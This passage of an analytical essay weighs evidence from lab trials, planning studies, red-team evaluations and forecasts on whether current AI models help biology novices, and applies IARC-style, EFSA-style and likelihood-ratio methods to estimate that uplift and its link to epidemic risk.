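So few people finished that the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they planned only after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

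*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The result does not rule out a smaller effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

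Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined why AI helped so little in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly at one planning step that needed no laboratory skill. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use a choice and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

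The result partly reflects wrong advice from the AI models, not just novices' lack of practical skill. If all 60 people in the AI group who reached this step had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is generous, because people who found the right plan despite poor advice were probably more capable than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

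### Developers' trials and red teams

Several organisations have asked people to plan an attack on paper, with and without AI. An early RAND study of models from 2023 used 15 red teams and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. Anthropic had a similar null result in 2024 when it tested basic laboratory procedures. But in a later test that gave participants up to two days to write a plan, those who used its Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer serious errors, according to Último Segundo. Anthropic then added stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its models gave meaningful help.

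Amazon has published the most detailed of these studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, equal to at least 10% of the grading scale, and present both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one.

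The Amazon team found no material uplift in biology, which showed the least uplift of the four fields. The team's rule makes false alarms unlikely but real effects easier to miss. If each comparison had a 70% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 49% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are predictions of what would have worked.

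Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller planning trial that compared its model with a rival, Kimi K3, and found no significant difference. The comparison is evidence about whether releasing one more model adds to the danger, but not about whether AI helps people who would otherwise have only a search engine.

Other evidence from developers concerns people who are not novices. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 was about well-resourced attackers, and the misuse attempts it says it blocked in 2026 came from scientists. Those attempts show that some people want this kind of help, but not that an untrained person could use it.

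### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to forecast the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, both well above the actual rates.

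Virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, expected 8% and 16%. The differences between these groups are uncertain because the groups were small. But forecasters as a whole expected far more help than the trial found. This is a reason to discount expert estimates that rely mainly on benchmark scores.

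Experts also disagree about how much practical skill matters. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on novices' lack of laboratory experience. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy considers the effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk relatively limited, according to Enikos, a Greek news site that summarised a New York Times analysis.

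### An IARC-style table

To use a table like IARC's, an assessor must first decide which AI evidence corresponds to studies of people, animal experiments and mechanistic work, though none of the matches is exact.

Laboratory trials with novices are the closest counterpart to human studies, because they observe the people of concern doing physical work. Planning and computer-based trials resemble animal experiments, because researchers control who gets AI but measure its effect on a substitute for the real task. Benchmarks and red-team demonstrations are mechanistic evidence, since they show how a model could help without showing that anyone benefits. Forecasts don't belong in any stream, because IARC treats expert judgement as the way to weigh evidence, not as evidence itself.

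| IARC stream | AI counterpart | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of people | Laboratory trials with novices | Limited for some benefit, inadequate for doubled success |
| Animal experiments | Planning and computer-based trials | Sufficient |
| Mechanistic evidence | Tests of AI models alone | Strong, but not in people who used AI |

The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Anthropic meet IARC's two-study rule for "sufficient". As with glyphosate, the negative results from Amazon and RAND do not change the rating.

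The verdict then depends on how the laboratory trial's evidence is rated. If it is "limited", the table gives "probably helps", equivalent to Group 2A. If it is "inadequate", the table gives "possibly helps", equivalent to Group 2B, because none of the strong evidence comes from people doing the real task. "Inadequate" fits the question better, since the best estimate is well short of a doubling and the result on the registered outcome was slightly against a benefit from AI.

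A stricter assessor could object that the counterpart of cancer in people is an actual attack that AI made possible. On that view there is no human evidence, the laboratory trial counts as part of the animal evidence, and the rating is again "possibly".

Assigning studies to streams also risks double counting. The 57 participants in Zhang and colleagues' study were people using AI, so an assessor could call the results strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people. If the study also stayed in the animal stream, the table would give "known to help", the equivalent of Group 1, even though one study had supplied most of the evidence for both streams' ratings.

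IARC's table is also based on the agent staying the same, so it has no step for adjusting when the agent changes. PFOA is the same molecule in every study, but the AI models in the laboratory trial were already more than a year old by late 2026.

### An EFSA-style assessment

EFSA's procedure does have such a step, because it treats relevance as a separate source of uncertainty.

| Line of evidence | Reliability | Relevance to novices using current models | Points towards |
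|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Good, though models may have seen some questions | Low: no novices and no physical work | Help |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fair: a large effect, but only ten people did the written questions | Fair: novices, but at a computer | Large help |
| Developers' planning trials | Fair: Amazon's graders were blinded, but developers tested their own models | Fair: nobody carried out the plans | Mixed |
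| Hong and colleagues | Good design, but few successes | High for the task, low for the models | Little or modest help |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Fair: they knew the trial's result beforehand | High for the models, but for one planning step | More help from newer models |

The computer-based and laboratory results look inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues' interval, converted from odds to a ratio of success rates, runs from about 2.4 to 5.3. The laboratory interval of 0.74 to 2.62 barely overlaps it, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Differences in relevance explain more of the gap, because novices in a laboratory must turn even good advice into physical work, and in 2025 they often received bad advice.

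A panel could then turn the laboratory result into a probability. If the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 describes the panel's uncertainty, there is about a 14% chance that the mid-2025 models at least doubled a novice's success on a typical task. The panel could then adjust that probability for how much better the 2026 models are.

| Improvement in the ratio since mid-2025 | Best estimate for current models | Chance that they at least double success |
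|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 14% |
| 1.4 times | 2.0 | About 50% |
| 2 times | 2.84 | 86% |

The reanalysis gives some support for a figure between 1 and 2. Perfect advice might have doubled the AI group's success on one task, but would probably have mattered less on the others. A panel that considered that whole range plausible would end up near 50%, which EFSA calls "As Likely As Not", with a best estimate of 2.0 and a range of about 1.0 to 4.1. The laboratory trial supplies the starting figure, but the adjustment for newer models determines the answer, and that adjustment rests on a reanalysis of one planning step.

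### The likelihood ratio

The odds rule asks how much more probable the trial's result is if AI doubles success than if it has no effect. With the pooled estimate of 1.42, the calculation on a logarithmic scale is:

1. The natural logarithm of 1.42 is 0.351. No effect is 0, and a doubling is 0.693.
2. The logarithms of the interval's ends, 0.74 and 2.62, are −0.301 and 0.963. The distance between them is 1.264. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.323.
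3. The estimate is 1.09 standard errors from no effect and 1.06 from a doubling.
4. The likelihood ratio is the exponential of (1.09² − 1.06²) ÷ 2, or about 1.03.

The trial therefore barely separates the two hypotheses, because its estimate of 1.42 is almost exactly at the midpoint between no effect and a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 1.41. An estimate of exactly 2 would have favoured a doubling by about 10 to 1, and one of exactly 1 would have favoured no effect by the same margin. Rounding 1.42 to 1.4 changes the ratio to 0.93, which is equally uninformative.

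The trial does count against larger effects. By the same method, it favours no effect over a tripling by about 8 to 1 and over a quadrupling by nearly 100 to 1. This agrees with Active Site's reading, but it applies only to models from mid-2025.

The calculation assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. It also treats the interval as if it came from the data alone, although the statistical model behind it included prior assumptions and an allowance for differences between tasks. The choice of outcome matters more than these assumptions. The registered outcome, 4 successes versus 5, gives a ratio of about 0.34, or 3 to 1 against a doubling. The approximation is rough with only nine successes, and calculating directly from the counts gives about 0.41. An assessor cannot multiply either ratio by the one from the pooled estimate, because the same people produced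 both results.

Many readers will know only that the difference was not significant, which is weak evidence against a doubling of the odds. If the odds did double, a trial with 36% power to detect this would give a non-significant result 64% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time if there were no effect. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.67.

To reach an overall probability, an assessor must also supply ratios for the rest of the evidence. The probabilities below are invented and leave out the developers' planning trials because those trials had mixed results.

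| Evidence | Probability if current models double success | Probability if they have no effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark scores | 95% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Large benefit at a computer | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Newer models correct earlier mistakes | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |

Multiplying these three by the trial's 1.03 gives about 5. But the three are not independent, because they all largely measure the models' knowledge. The people and organizations behind them also overlap. The lead researcher on the Virology Capabilities Test works at SecureBio, which co-produced the reanalysis, and helped run the computer-based study, which used the test. With a correlation of 0.5 between the three, the formula for dependent evidence reduces the result to about 2.3.

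An assessor who starts at even odds then reaches about 70%, and one who starts at odds of 1 to 4 reaches about 36%. Without the correction, they would reach 83% and 56%. Using the registered outcome instead of the pooled one would give corrected figures of 43% and 16%, but these would be too low for current models because the trial tested earlier models.

### Where the methods agree

| Method | Answer | Judgement that matters most |
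|---|---|---|
| IARC-style table | "Possibly helps", or "probably" under a looser reading | Whether an imprecise positive trial counts as "limited" or "inadequate" |
| EFSA-style assessment | About 50%, with 14% and 86% at the extremes | How much newer models have improved |
| Likelihood ratios | 36% to 70%, depending on the starting odds | The starting odds and the invented ratios for benchmarks |

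None of the methods supports the claim that current models are known to double a novice's success, or the claim that they don't help. The laboratory trial cannot settle the question under any of them, for different reasons. The trial gets little weight in the table because it is too imprecise, the EFSA-style assessment widens the range around the trial's result to allow for newer models, and the trial's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

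The most useful new evidence would be a much larger laboratory trial with current models. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Easier tasks could reduce that number but would be less like the real problem. Scoring each step separately, as Hong and colleagues recommend, would also help.

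The *International AI Safety Report 2026* addresses the question in prose. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it finds that general-purpose AI can give laboratory instructions and help solve experimental problems, but that substantial uncertainty remains about how much this raises real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such weapons. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

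That conclusion is compatible with all three calculations. It also separates what the models can do from what is likely to happen, a distinction that a single figure such as 50% can obscure. But "substantial uncertainty" could describe a probability of 10% or 70%, and a government might respond very differently to each. By the test that Hardy and colleagues set for EFSA's panels, the statement needs to give at least a range of probabilities.

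A range would also have made the report easier to update. The report was out by 3 February 2026, two weeks before Hong and colleagues published the trial. If it had given a probability of doubled success, a reader could have applied the trial's ratio of 1.03 and seen that the probability hardly changed. With only a verbal conclusion, a reader might take "no significant difference" as reassurance.

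### From a novice's success to an outbreak

Doubling a novice's success at a laboratory task would not double the risk of an epidemic. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeed, compared with 5% of those without it. Given that fivefold benefit, their median forecast only roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

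The link is weaker partly because "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on novices. An attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught. The laboratory trial tested none of these, and its organisers supplied the equipment and materials.

Other estimates suggest a stronger link. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters considered a similar epidemic. The median expert put its annual probability at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These forecasts relied partly on a benchmark score, and the laboratory trial has since shown that such a score can be a poor guide to how much AI helps novices.

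*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead bases its estimate on people's abilities: the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus and helped them plan an attack. There is no evidence yet of an increase of that size, since the group with AI in the laboratory trial did no better on the core tasks than the group without it.

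Forecasters also disagree widely about the starting risk. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Learning the trial's result and one another's forecasts narrowed the range considerably. Some forecasters may have moved towards the group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had not seen each other's answers.
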